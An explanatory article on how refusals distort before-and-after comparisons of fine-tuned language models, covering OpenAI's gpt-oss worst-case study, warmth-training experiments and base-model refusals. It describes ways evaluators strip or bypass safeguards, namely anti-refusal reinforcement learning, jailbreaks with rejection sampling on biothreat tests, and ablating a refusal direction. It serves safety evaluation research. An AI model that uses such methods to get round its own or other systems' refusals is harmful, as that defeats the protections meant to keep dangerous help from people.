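# Refusals and Baselines When Fine-Tuned Language Models Are Compared with Untuned Ones

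## What goes wrong when an untuned model refuses a test question?

Fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a language model after its main training, perhaps to add a skill, teach it about a field such as medicine, or change the tone of its answers. Researchers usually measure the effect by giving the model the same test before and after fine-tuning and comparing the scores. This comparison is misleading if the untuned model refuses some of the questions, because a refusal normally earns no marks. The starting score is then too low, and the model seems to have learned more from fine-tuning than it did.

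A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A chat model, such as the assistants most people use, has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful requests. The untuned model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning that a researcher wants to study, and it can be a base model or a chat model. If a hospital trains an off-the-shelf chat model on clinical notes, the off-the-shelf model is the untuned model, even though it has already been trained to behave like an assistant, and the model that results is the fine-tuned model.

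The untuned model is the usual baseline because it has the same design and earlier training as the fine-tuned one. In principle the two differ only in the fine-tuning, so a difference in their scores should come from the fine-tuning. Another company's model would also differ in data and size, and nobody could separate the effects of those differences from the effect of fine-tuning.

The two models may differ in how often they refuse to answer. A refusal is a response that declines the task, whether or not the model could have done it, and the refusal rate is the share of test questions that a model declines. Refusal rates vary widely among chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the training data that teaches models to refuse, found that one released chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with roughly 70% of the requests on a test of harmful queries. The study's main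 analysis used base models, because companies don't disclose how they trained their chat models and outsiders cannot tell where the refusals come from. Two researchers could apply the same fine-tuning to two chat models of equal knowledge and report quite different gains because one starting model refused more questions.

### Ability and willingness

A model's test score depends on its ability, meaning what it can do, and its willingness, meaning how often it attempts what it is asked to do. Willingness here implies nothing about motives. Researchers make much the same distinction in other terms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do.

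In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the distinction between ability and tendency mathematically. In their model, the further a system's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely it is to answer correctly. For tendencies, which they call propensities, success is most likely within a band, and a system can fall below or above it. One tendency they measured runs from holding back when unsure to making claims about things outside one's knowledge, and a test can penalize either extreme. They predicted a system's performance on a task better when they used ability and tendencies together than when they used only one.

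A model's ability to answer dangerous questions can differ widely from its willingness to do so. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, measured the two separately in four chat models of 2024. To measure ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probe knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and had an automated grader judge whether each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on the multiple-choice questions.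 The sample of 39 requests is small, and the researchers do not present their figures as definitive. Still, a tester who used only the open requests and took each refusal as a lack of knowledge would have judged o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about equally knowledgeable.

How a tester should treat refusals depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of whether a product is safe to release to the public should count refusals, since safety training is meant to make the model decline requests such as one for help with a nerve agent. Refusals should not lower the score on a test of latent ability, the ability a model has whether or not it shows it. Researchers need to measure latent ability to learn what fine-tuning taught, and regulators need to measure it in a model whose safeguards somebody might strip away. A hospital choosing an assistant cares how many questions get a correct answer, and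 a refusal to answer a question about a legitimate dose is no more useful to it than a wrong answer.

Sometimes one study has to treat refusals differently from task to task. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals as correct on a test of disinformation, where declining is the desired behavior, and removed them from the results on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) treats a high refusal rate as better on harmful tasks and a low rate as better on the harmless versions of tasks from the same benchmark.

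Counting a refusal as a pass can also give misleading results. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which examines tests for social bias, found that the automated judges able to tell biased from unbiased text rated refusals as unbiased. If a model refused requests about one group more often, the test therefore reported less bias against that group. So even for a safety test, researchers need to decide what a refusal means in that setting.

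### The arithmetic of a false gain

Suppose a test has N questions. A model refuses R of them and gets C right out of the N − R that it attempts. If a refusal scores zero, the overall score is C/N. That fraction is the product of two others, (N − R)/N and C/(N − R), which gives the identity:

**observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions**

Accuracy on answered questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted. This applies to any model or subject when results are graded this way.

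Take an untuned model that refuses 60% of the questions and is right on half of what it answers. It scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. After fine-tuning, the model refuses nothing and is still right half the time, so it scores 1.0 × 0.5, or 50%. On a test of 100 questions the results look like this:

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Observed score | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
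| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

If the untuned model would also have been right on half of the questions it refused, none of the 30-point gain on the test is new knowledge or skill. Users still benefit, because they get 50 correct answers instead of 20. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the untuned model's score would hint at the problem, because it is below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing.

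Real comparisons usually mix the two effects. Write r₀ and a₀ for the untuned model's refusal rate and its accuracy on answered questions, and r₁ and a₁ for the same quantities after fine-tuning. The gain then splits into two terms:

gain = (1 − r₀)(a₁ − a₀) + (r₀ − r₁)a₁

The left term comes from better answers and the right term from fewer refusals. In the example, the left term is zero and the right term is 0.6 × 0.5, which accounts for all 30 points. Under this formula, fewer refusals can never add more points than the drop in the refusal rate, so a model that refused 4% of a test can gain at most 4 points this way.

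Equal refusal rates cause a different error by making a real improvement look smaller. If both models refuse 60% of the questions, refusals count as wrong answers, and accuracy on answered questions rises from 50% to 70%, the measured gain is 8 points instead of 20.

Differences this large appear in published results, at least between different models. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 short factual questions to 13 models and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, for an overall score of 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 94.6% and got 53.8% of those right, for an overall score of 50.9%. Their overall scores differ by almost 32 points, although their accuracy on attempted questions is nearly identical. The two measures can also rank models differently.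 GPT-4o scored higher overall than GPT-5 Mini (34.4% against 17.3%), but GPT-5 Mini was right more often on the questions it attempted (42.8% against 35.5%).

We can't conclude that Claude Opus 4 knew as much as GPT-5. The "not attempted" grade covers all non-answers, including "I don't know" and hedges between two candidates, and a model that declines to answer when it is unsure will look accurate on the questions it does answer. The identity separates the two factors in a score, but it doesn't show how the model would have done on the questions it skipped.

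Some refusals reflect inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals by whether the model cited the harmfulness of the request, its lack of the necessary tools, both, or neither. A score of zero is fair when the model lacks a tool the task requires, but it is a poor measure of ability when the model refused only because the request looked harmful.

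Fewer refusals also do not guarantee more successes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared a language model, GPT-6-Luna, with a drug-research agent built on top of it. When asked directly for harmful content, the plain model refused 46.0% of the time and gave a successful harmful answer 2.7% of the time. The agent refused 8.7% of the time, but gave a successful harmful answer just 1.3% of the time.

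For these reasons, it helps to report the refusal rate and the score on runs without a refusal separately. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use tools, reports both alongside the overall score, so a reader can check how much of a difference between two models comes from each.

### When fine-tuning adds refusals

The opposite error is also possible. If fine-tuning makes a model decline more questions, its score falls and it seems to have forgotten things it may still know.

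*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), a paper on training models to refuse questions they can't answer, gives a hypothetical example with 100 questions. The untuned model answers all of them, 50 right and 50 wrong. After fine-tuning, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and refuses 50. Its score on all 100 questions drops from 50% to 30%, while its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 50% to 60%. Of the 20 correct answers lost, 10 became errors and 10 became refusals, so half of the apparent loss may not be a loss of ability.

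Suppose instead that the model refuses every question it would have got wrong, and nothing else changes. The observed score stays at 50%, but accuracy on answered questions rises to 100%, although the model has learned no new facts. In this case the observed score is the better guide to what the model knows. Excluding refusals therefore does not always correct the score, because it rewards a model for refusing questions it would have got wrong.

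*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also produced this effect in an experiment. It trained models on two simple copying tasks and then fine-tuned them to refuse one. In models whose earlier training had balanced the tasks, accuracy on the task they should have kept doing fell for a while and then recovered, because the models had temporarily begun to refuse both. A researcher who tested them at the low point would have recorded these refusals as a loss of skill.

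Fine-tuning can raise or lower the number of refusals depending on the training data, even for a single model and a single test. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters refused 633 times on a set of medical exam questions before any fine-tuning. Training it to sound warm cut the count to 50, and training it to sound cold raised it to 710. But warm training raised a Mistral model's count on trivia questions from 14 to 147. If the researchers had scored those refusals as zeros, the effects of training for tone would have looked like changes in the models' knowledge.

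When neither model refuses, each model's observed score equals its accuracy on the questions it answered, so refusals don't distort the difference between the two scores. The problem therefore affects only some tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran four biology tests on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Only one drew substantial refusals, and the released model scored 0.0 on it.

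Researchers can handle refusals in three ways. They can identify the refusals and either exclude them from the accuracy figure or report them beside it. They can prompt the untuned model in a way that makes an attempt more likely, for instance by showing it a few solved examples first. Or they can replace the untuned model as the baseline with one that seldom refuses, such as a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request.

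## How much have refusals changed published comparisons?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of chat models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) anybody can download and train further. A company can't take such models back, so OpenAI wanted to know before the release how dangerous somebody could make them. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's study, note that developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of the danger from determined attackers, who can train the refusals away. The researchers therefore did what an attacker might do and measured the results, which include the score of 0.0 mentioned earlier.

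### The gpt-oss study

The researchers worked with a near-final copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared several versions of it:

- The released version refuses unsafe requests. In this comparison it is the untuned model.
- The anti-refusal version went through an extra round of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards desired outputs. Here the researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
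- The biology version learned from biology questions and from practice with a web browser, and its training also included the anti-refusal data.
- The cybersecurity version practiced on 264 hacking puzzles, with a browser and a command line to work with.

The anti-refusal version is the important baseline for measuring what the model learned from fine-tuning. The biology training changed both the model's knowledge and its willingness to answer, so comparing only the released and biology versions would have mixed the two effects.

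For comparison, the researchers tested three open models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3. They also had scores from human experts on the biology tests.

Only one of the four main biology tests drew many refusals. It consists of long-form questions about creating biological threats, and an automated grader marks the answers against a detailed rubric. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused, while the biology version scored higher than the experts. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the training had turned a model with no relevant knowledge into one that outperforms specialists.

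The earlier formula for splitting a gain can't be used to work out how much of this gain came from learning. If the untuned model refuses every question, r₀ is 1 and the term for better answers disappears, so the whole gain counts as fewer refusals, however much the model learned. Because the untuned model answered no questions, it has no accuracy on answered questions, and the researchers needed another baseline.

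The anti-refusal version can serve as a baseline, since it separates the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the remaining training. Wallace and colleagues attribute some of the biology version's progress to greater ability in biology, but most of it to the anti-refusal training and the browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that every version trained not to refuse seemed able to handle all the parts of the long-form test. The released model therefore seems to have already had much of this ability, even though it scored zero.

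The other three biology tests, which cover practical know-how and errors in laboratory protocols, are consistent with this. The released model seldom refused them, and fine-tuning didn't lift gpt-oss above the expert scores of 54%, 80% and 36.4%. The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the test that the released model had refused. This doesn't prove that refusals explain the difference, because the tests cover different skills and the refused test also had the lowest expert score, 20%.

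Before the release, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's study and made 17 recommendations. One of the six it marked highly urgent was to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning and to say which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. METR later counted this request as met, citing graphs that show the anti-refusal version separately and details of how OpenAI trained it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

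In cybersecurity, by contrast, the original gpt-oss never refused, and fine-tuning added little. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The version fine-tuned for cybersecurity did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. On a harder test that simulates whole computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Access to a browser hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

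The two main sources of the biology gain were therefore missing in cybersecurity. This fits the view that refusals had inflated the biology gain, but the two subjects also differ in other ways. Most cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind, which probably left less for further training to improve.

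### Did the researchers treat the other models alike?

The other models also refused long-form biology questions, but the researchers got round those refusals with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) and rejection sampling (drawing several responses and discarding the unwanted ones). They let the released gpt-oss's refusals stand. Its score of zero accurately describes how it behaves when asked plainly, while the other models' scores describe what they can do once a tester has worked around their refusals. Comparing these scores therefore can't show which model knows more.

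This affects one of the arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The researchers say that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. But the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form test, so any model that gives a few acceptable answers will beat it. Their comparison with the biology version is more informative. The three other open models matched that version on the long-form test, within the margin of error. A jailbreak can also make answers worse, so the other models may have been more capable than their scores suggest.

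The other open models were also at a disadvantage because they got no equivalent fine-tuning and, in OpenAI's own tests, no browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are underestimating what an attacker could get out of those models. They expect most of the differences in set-up to favor gpt-oss, so if another model still outscores it, that model is probably more capable.

This defense is reasonable given that OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. Handicapping the other models makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it is, so a fairer test would probably have strengthened the case for release. The defense is weaker if the question is how the models' abilities compare. OpenAI narrowed the gap somewhat in tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, by giving DeepSeek R1 a browser. The fine-tuned gpt-oss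 still led by about 3 to 5 points on average, though OpenAI says R1's browsing set-up introduced some uncertainty.

The researchers used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 for biology and the released version for cybersecurity. This inconsistency probably makes little difference, because the released o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in the cybersecurity tests. A puzzle also counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so a single refused attempt would seldom change the result. In the model card, the cybersecurity version of gpt-oss scores 3 points below o3 on the professional puzzles, and any correction for o3's refusals would widen that gap.

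In biology, however, OpenAI says that its closed models also refused on the long-form test, though not on the milder ones. If the researchers had used the released o3 on the long-form test, refusals would have lowered the score they used as an upper bound on what an attacker could get. Gpt-oss might then have seemed to exceed o3 only because it had undergone anti-refusal training and o3 hadn't.

One outside reviewer proposed scoring the closed models' refusals as zero, to see how far open models could fill the gaps those refusals leave. OpenAI declined, saying that refusals on a single test wouldn't show much about requests that are actually malicious. This limited point seems right, since most of OpenAI's tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a model that answers all the stand-ins may still refuse the dangerous tasks themselves.

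### Refusals and missing knowledge

In a smaller comparison, the gpt-oss study also dealt with refusals before drawing any conclusion about knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It wanted to know whether this had reduced the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI's o4-mini was a natural comparison because it scores about the same on general tests but was trained without the same cuts.

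If the researchers had compared the two released models, they might have mistaken extra refusals by gpt-oss for missing knowledge. So they gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss before comparing their scores. The two models performed similarly in biology, as they did on the general tests, and the researchers concluded that halving the data made no substantial difference.

Treating refusals equally makes this conclusion more credible, but o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in more than their biology data. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been the stronger of the two in biology, filtering could have weakened it in a way the comparison can't detect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model's performance.

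### Models tuned to sound warm or cold

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the 2025 preprint mentioned earlier, describes an experiment with five chat models in which far more ordinary questions drew refusals. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content, and trained the models on the result. As a check, they trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies.

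The researchers then tested the models on medical exam questions, trivia, common misconceptions and disinformation. On average, warm training raised the error rate by about 7.4 percentage points. To keep refusals from distorting this figure, they searched every response for phrases such as "I cannot", "as an AI" and "I do not have" and dropped the matches, except on the disinformation test, where refusals counted as correct.

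The table gives the refusal counts before and after warm training on the three tests from which the researchers removed refusals:

| Model | Medical exam | Trivia | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 → 50 | 18 → 80 | 184 → 66 |
| Llama-8B | 708 → 56 | 45 → 61 | 129 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 35 | 3 → 4 | 130 → 80 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 → 91 | 14 → 147 | 94 → 261 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 → 64 | 7 → 93 | 266 → 124 |

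Each count is out of 14,000 responses. The researchers drew 500 questions for each of these tests and asked them in many variants, some of which added the user's mood or a mistaken belief. Llama-70B's refusals fell from 633 (4.5%) to 50 (0.4%), while cold training raised them to 710 (5.1%). Mistral-Small's tenfold rise on trivia was from 0.1% to 1.1%. The refusal rate changed by less than one percentage point in 11 of the 15 pairs of model and test. The largest change was 4.7 points, for Llama-8B on the medical questions.

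Changes of this size would have altered some results without overturning the main finding. After warm training, Llama-70B answered medical questions it had previously refused. If the researchers had scored refusals as wrong, this change could have raised its score by up to 4.2 points. Across the five models, warm training raised the error rate on this test by 8.6 points, so counting refusals as errors might have hidden a good part of Llama-70B's loss of accuracy.

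The disinformation test carries the opposite risk, because a model that stops refusing scores worse. Llama-70B's refusals fell from 67 to 12 out of 2,675 responses, which could have added about 2 points to its error rate. But across all five models, refusals rose slightly, from 145 to 166, so they can't account for the average increase in errors of 5.2 points.

Ten models (five original and five warm) gave 446,750 responses, and the preprint's main analysis covers 439,960 of them. That leaves out 6,790 responses, although the models refused only 3,625 times on the three filtered tests. When one version of a model refused a question, the researchers probably dropped the other version's answer as well, so that both were judged on the same questions.

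The original Llama-70B's scores also suggest that the researchers dropped questions in pairs, which would make the untuned model's score depend slightly on which model it was compared with. Its accuracy on the unmodified questions is 78.46% in the comparison with the warm version, 78.25% with the cold one and 78.07% with a model that was only prompted to be warm. These scores differ by less than half a percentage point, but the effect would be larger if one of the models refused often, and dropping refused questions can itself introduce bias.

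The counts are also less certain than they look, because training for tone changes the wording that the search relied on. A warm model might decline in friendly terms that match none of the phrases. It might also write "I can't imagine how hard this must be" and then answer the question, and a search for "I can't" would record that as a refusal. The search also counts admissions of ignorance, which the researchers deliberately defined as refusals. Some of the movement in the table could therefore come from changes in style or in the rate of such admissions.

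The researchers took some care to preserve the models' refusals, and kept refusals in the training conversations. They also checked the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where the warm and original versions refused at similar rates. Yet the two Llama models refused far fewer medical questions after warm training. A stable refusal rate on harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee a stable rate on a test of ordinary knowledge, so researchers comparing scores on a test have to count refusals on that test.

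*Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The published version follows the same rule for refusals and reports almost the same results. It analyzes 439,792 responses, 168 fewer than the preprint, and the average increase in errors is still 7.43 points. The increase on the disinformation test changed from 5.2 to 5.4 points. The published version also adds a cold version of GPT-4o, which performed about as well as the original.

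### How common is the problem?

Two tests of factual knowledge in the gpt-oss model card show that non-answers can matter even on harmless subjects. Both compare different models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. One of them, PersonQA, covers publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reports the shares of questions that each model got right and wrong. The remainder, which must be non-answers, is 21% for gpt-oss-120b and 28% for o4-mini.

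o4-mini leads on PersonQA by about 6 points (35.6% against 29.8%) when non-answers are counted as wrong, and by about 12 points (49.7% against 37.8%) when each model is scored only on the questions it answered. The larger lead may only mean that o4-mini declines to answer more often when its confidence is low. On SimpleQA, a general test of short factual questions, both models answered at least 95% of the questions, and the gap is between 6 and 7 points on either measure.

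Refusals wiped out the untuned model's score on one test about biological threats, but they had little effect on OpenAI's milder biology tests or in cybersecurity. In the warmth study, refusal rates usually shifted by less than a point, and the main exceptions were the two Llama models on medical questions. These cases suggest that refusals are probably a much smaller problem for a researcher who fine-tunes a chat model to be better at trivia than for one who studies dangerous biology.

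But we can't estimate from these cases what share of published fine-tuning results is wrong because of refusals. Wallace and colleagues examined a single family of models, and Ibrahim and colleagues examined five models that they had trained for tone. Neither group set out to sample the research literature. Both also reported their refusals, which makes their studies unrepresentative. If a study counts refusals as wrong answers and publishes only the total score, readers can't tell whether refusals distorted the result. The worst cases may well be among those studies, because the researchers had no refusal count in which to notice the problem.

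## Do base models refuse without having been trained to?

A researcher might try to avoid the problem by starting from a base model instead of a chat model, since nobody has trained a base model to decline requests. Two pieces of research from 2024, both of which Neel Nanda worked on, seem to disagree about whether this provides a baseline without refusals.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". They explained that a base model given a question is likely to write another question instead of an answer. A few months later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused, on average, 48% of the harmful requests they were given. Their chat versions refused 90%. Both the base and chat models refused 3% of harmless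 requests.

### What the two groups measured

Arditi and colleagues mainly studied chat models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. For each of 13 chat models, the researchers averaged the activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They call the result the refusal direction. Removing it from a chat model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

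Arditi and colleagues then ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions and measured how closely each model's activations lined up with the refusal direction of its chat version. The match was close for harmful instructions and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training uses a signal that the base model already has.

This finding is compatible with their statement that base models don't refuse. They caution that the direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger", and a base model could represent a request as dangerous and still continue the text. But the experiment doesn't support the statement, because they compared activations and did not count the base models' refusals. They also gave each base model a bare instruction followed by a line break, with nothing to suggest that an assistant would reply.

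Kissane and colleagues counted refusals to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next piece of text. Like the researchers who studied warm models, they searched for stock refusal phrases, but only at the start of each response. They also read through responses as a check. They expected this method to miss some refusals, particularly from base models, whose wording is less predictable.

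They prompted each base model differently:

- Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, got the same chat template as its chat version. A chat template is a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins.
- Gemma 2 9B, from Google, mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when it got its usual template. The researchers changed the label on the reply to "assistant" and added colons after the labels.
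- LLaMA 1 7B, from Meta, got plain labels for the user and the assistant. Vicuna 7B, the chat model built from it, normally also gets a system prompt, an introductory text that describes a helpful and polite AI assistant. The researchers left this out for the base model so that it couldn't pick up the behavior from the description.

In all three formats, the next piece of text is a reply from somebody labeled "assistant". Arditi and colleagues were describing what a base model does with a bare instruction, while Kissane and colleagues measured what it writes when the text calls for an assistant's reply, so both could be right.

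Other base models refuse less often. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It also detected refusals by looking for refusal phrases at the start of each response. A comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues gives results for an older model, Pythia 12B, with two prompts, one with only user and assistant labels and one that also included Vicuna's system prompt.

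| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused by chat version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | 3% | 90% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 1% | 98% | Du and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, labels only | 13% | not given | not given | comment on Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, with system prompt | 100% | not given | not given | comment on Kissane and colleagues |

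*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, but every later version refused nearly all of the selected prompts.

These rates are rough. With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% for a single model has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the studies used different requests. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. The contrast between 48% and 3% is harder to dismiss, because base models that produced stock apologies at random would have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

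### Where do the refusals come from?

One possible source of base models' refusals is ChatGPT. After its release in November 2022, people posted many of its responses online, including refusals, and developers who later gathered text from the web would have collected some of them. Alibaba and Google trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after that date, and many of these base models' refusals read like a chatbot's.

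LLaMA 1 is a useful test of this explanation because Meta collected all of its web text before November 2022. The rest of its training data, such as books and computer code, was unlikely to contain a chatbot's refusals. Yet LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even without Vicuna's system prompt. Kissane and colleagues add that another group had already found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ended in September 2022. So ChatGPT's responses can't be the whole explanation.

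They may still have affected how newer models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, but it didn't work in LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models and changed LLaMA 1 more deeply. But they acknowledge that the difference could be due to LLaMA 1 being a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction.

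Du and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the idea that, even in newer models, chat training merely strengthens what is already in the base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction they extracted from the base model had little in common with the one from the chat model. Removing the chat model's direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. They reached the same conclusion with Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models that Kissane and colleagues used.

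The two sets of results are compatible. The chat model's direction can control refusals in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues found, even if the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. But chat training seems to add something new, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a base model refuses the same questions as its chat version, just less often.

Another explanation is that developers now put more than ordinary web text into pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Lawrence Chan raised this possibility in a comment on the post, and Kissane and colleagues added it to their list of limitations. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included examples of instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. If a filter removes harmful answers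 but leaves refusals in place, the model becomes more likely to continue a text with a refusal.

Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen 1.5 was trained on data similar to Qwen2's, and LLaMA 1's refusals are also a problem for this explanation. A commenter who had proposed filtering as the main cause withdrew the suggestion because of those refusals, though he still thought filtered data might explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

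Developers can also deliberately teach a base model to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of conversations, adapted from harmful web pages, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant explains why it won't help. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Attempts to draw harmful text out of an ordinary base model succeeded 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with the reflections. These figures measure harmful output rather than refusals, but they show that developers can build in safety behavior before any fine-tuning.

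A model trained on RefuseWeb is still a base model in the usual sense, because it has only learned to predict text, some of which consists of refusals. *Refuse without Refusal*, the study of training data mentioned earlier, used base models because outsiders can't tell where a chat model's refusals come from. That reason is weaker when a company doesn't disclose its pretraining data, because outsiders then can't be sure where its base model's refusals come from either.

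### The effect of casting the model as an assistant

The results for Pythia suggest that the prompt also causes refusals. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text that predates ChatGPT, and it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only speaker labels. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful assistant, it refused all of them. The model was the same in both tests, so its training can't explain the difference. The format of the labels also changed slightly, but adding the description was a much larger change.

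A description of a *helpful* assistant leads to more refusals, perhaps because a polite assistant in ordinary writing will often say no when asked to help with a crime. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. On this view, the model is continuing a text in which one of the characters would plausibly refuse, and hasn't adopted a rule against harmful requests.

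Many of Pythia's refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Another suggestion in the comments is that people online often apologize for not being able to help and add that they don't know how. A base model could learn to refuse from such text, even with no chatbot output in its training data.

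Incompetent refusals make the 100% figure hard to interpret. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same system prompt, so it's unclear how many of the refusals had anything to do with harm. Pythia often wrote nonsense, and it might also have answered a request for a cake recipe by saying it didn't understand. In some cases it may really not have understood, and then a score of zero would be fair.

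The assistant role is probably the best explanation for refusals in older models, since it doesn't depend on chatbot text or special pretraining data. The explanations can also work together, because a prompt that introduces an assistant makes the model draw on whatever its training text contains about assistants, and in newer models that text probably includes many examples of chatbots refusing.

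### Evidence from 2026

If refusals come with the assistant role, training a base model to act as an assistant should make it refuse harmful requests, even if the training never mentions them. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) fine-tuned several open base models on conversations about harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests.

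The mathematics conversations contained no harmful requests, so the models' tendency to refuse probably came from pretraining. It didn't appear in every base model, which fits the wide range of rates in the table. Khursheed and colleagues give no refusal rates in their summary of this experiment, so the summary is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

A base model's behavior can also depend on the first few characters of its own response. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have published its training data. They supplied the first few tokens (the word fragments and punctuation marks that a model reads and writes) of the response and let the model continue. They used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language, such as a question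 about how to stop a running computer program.

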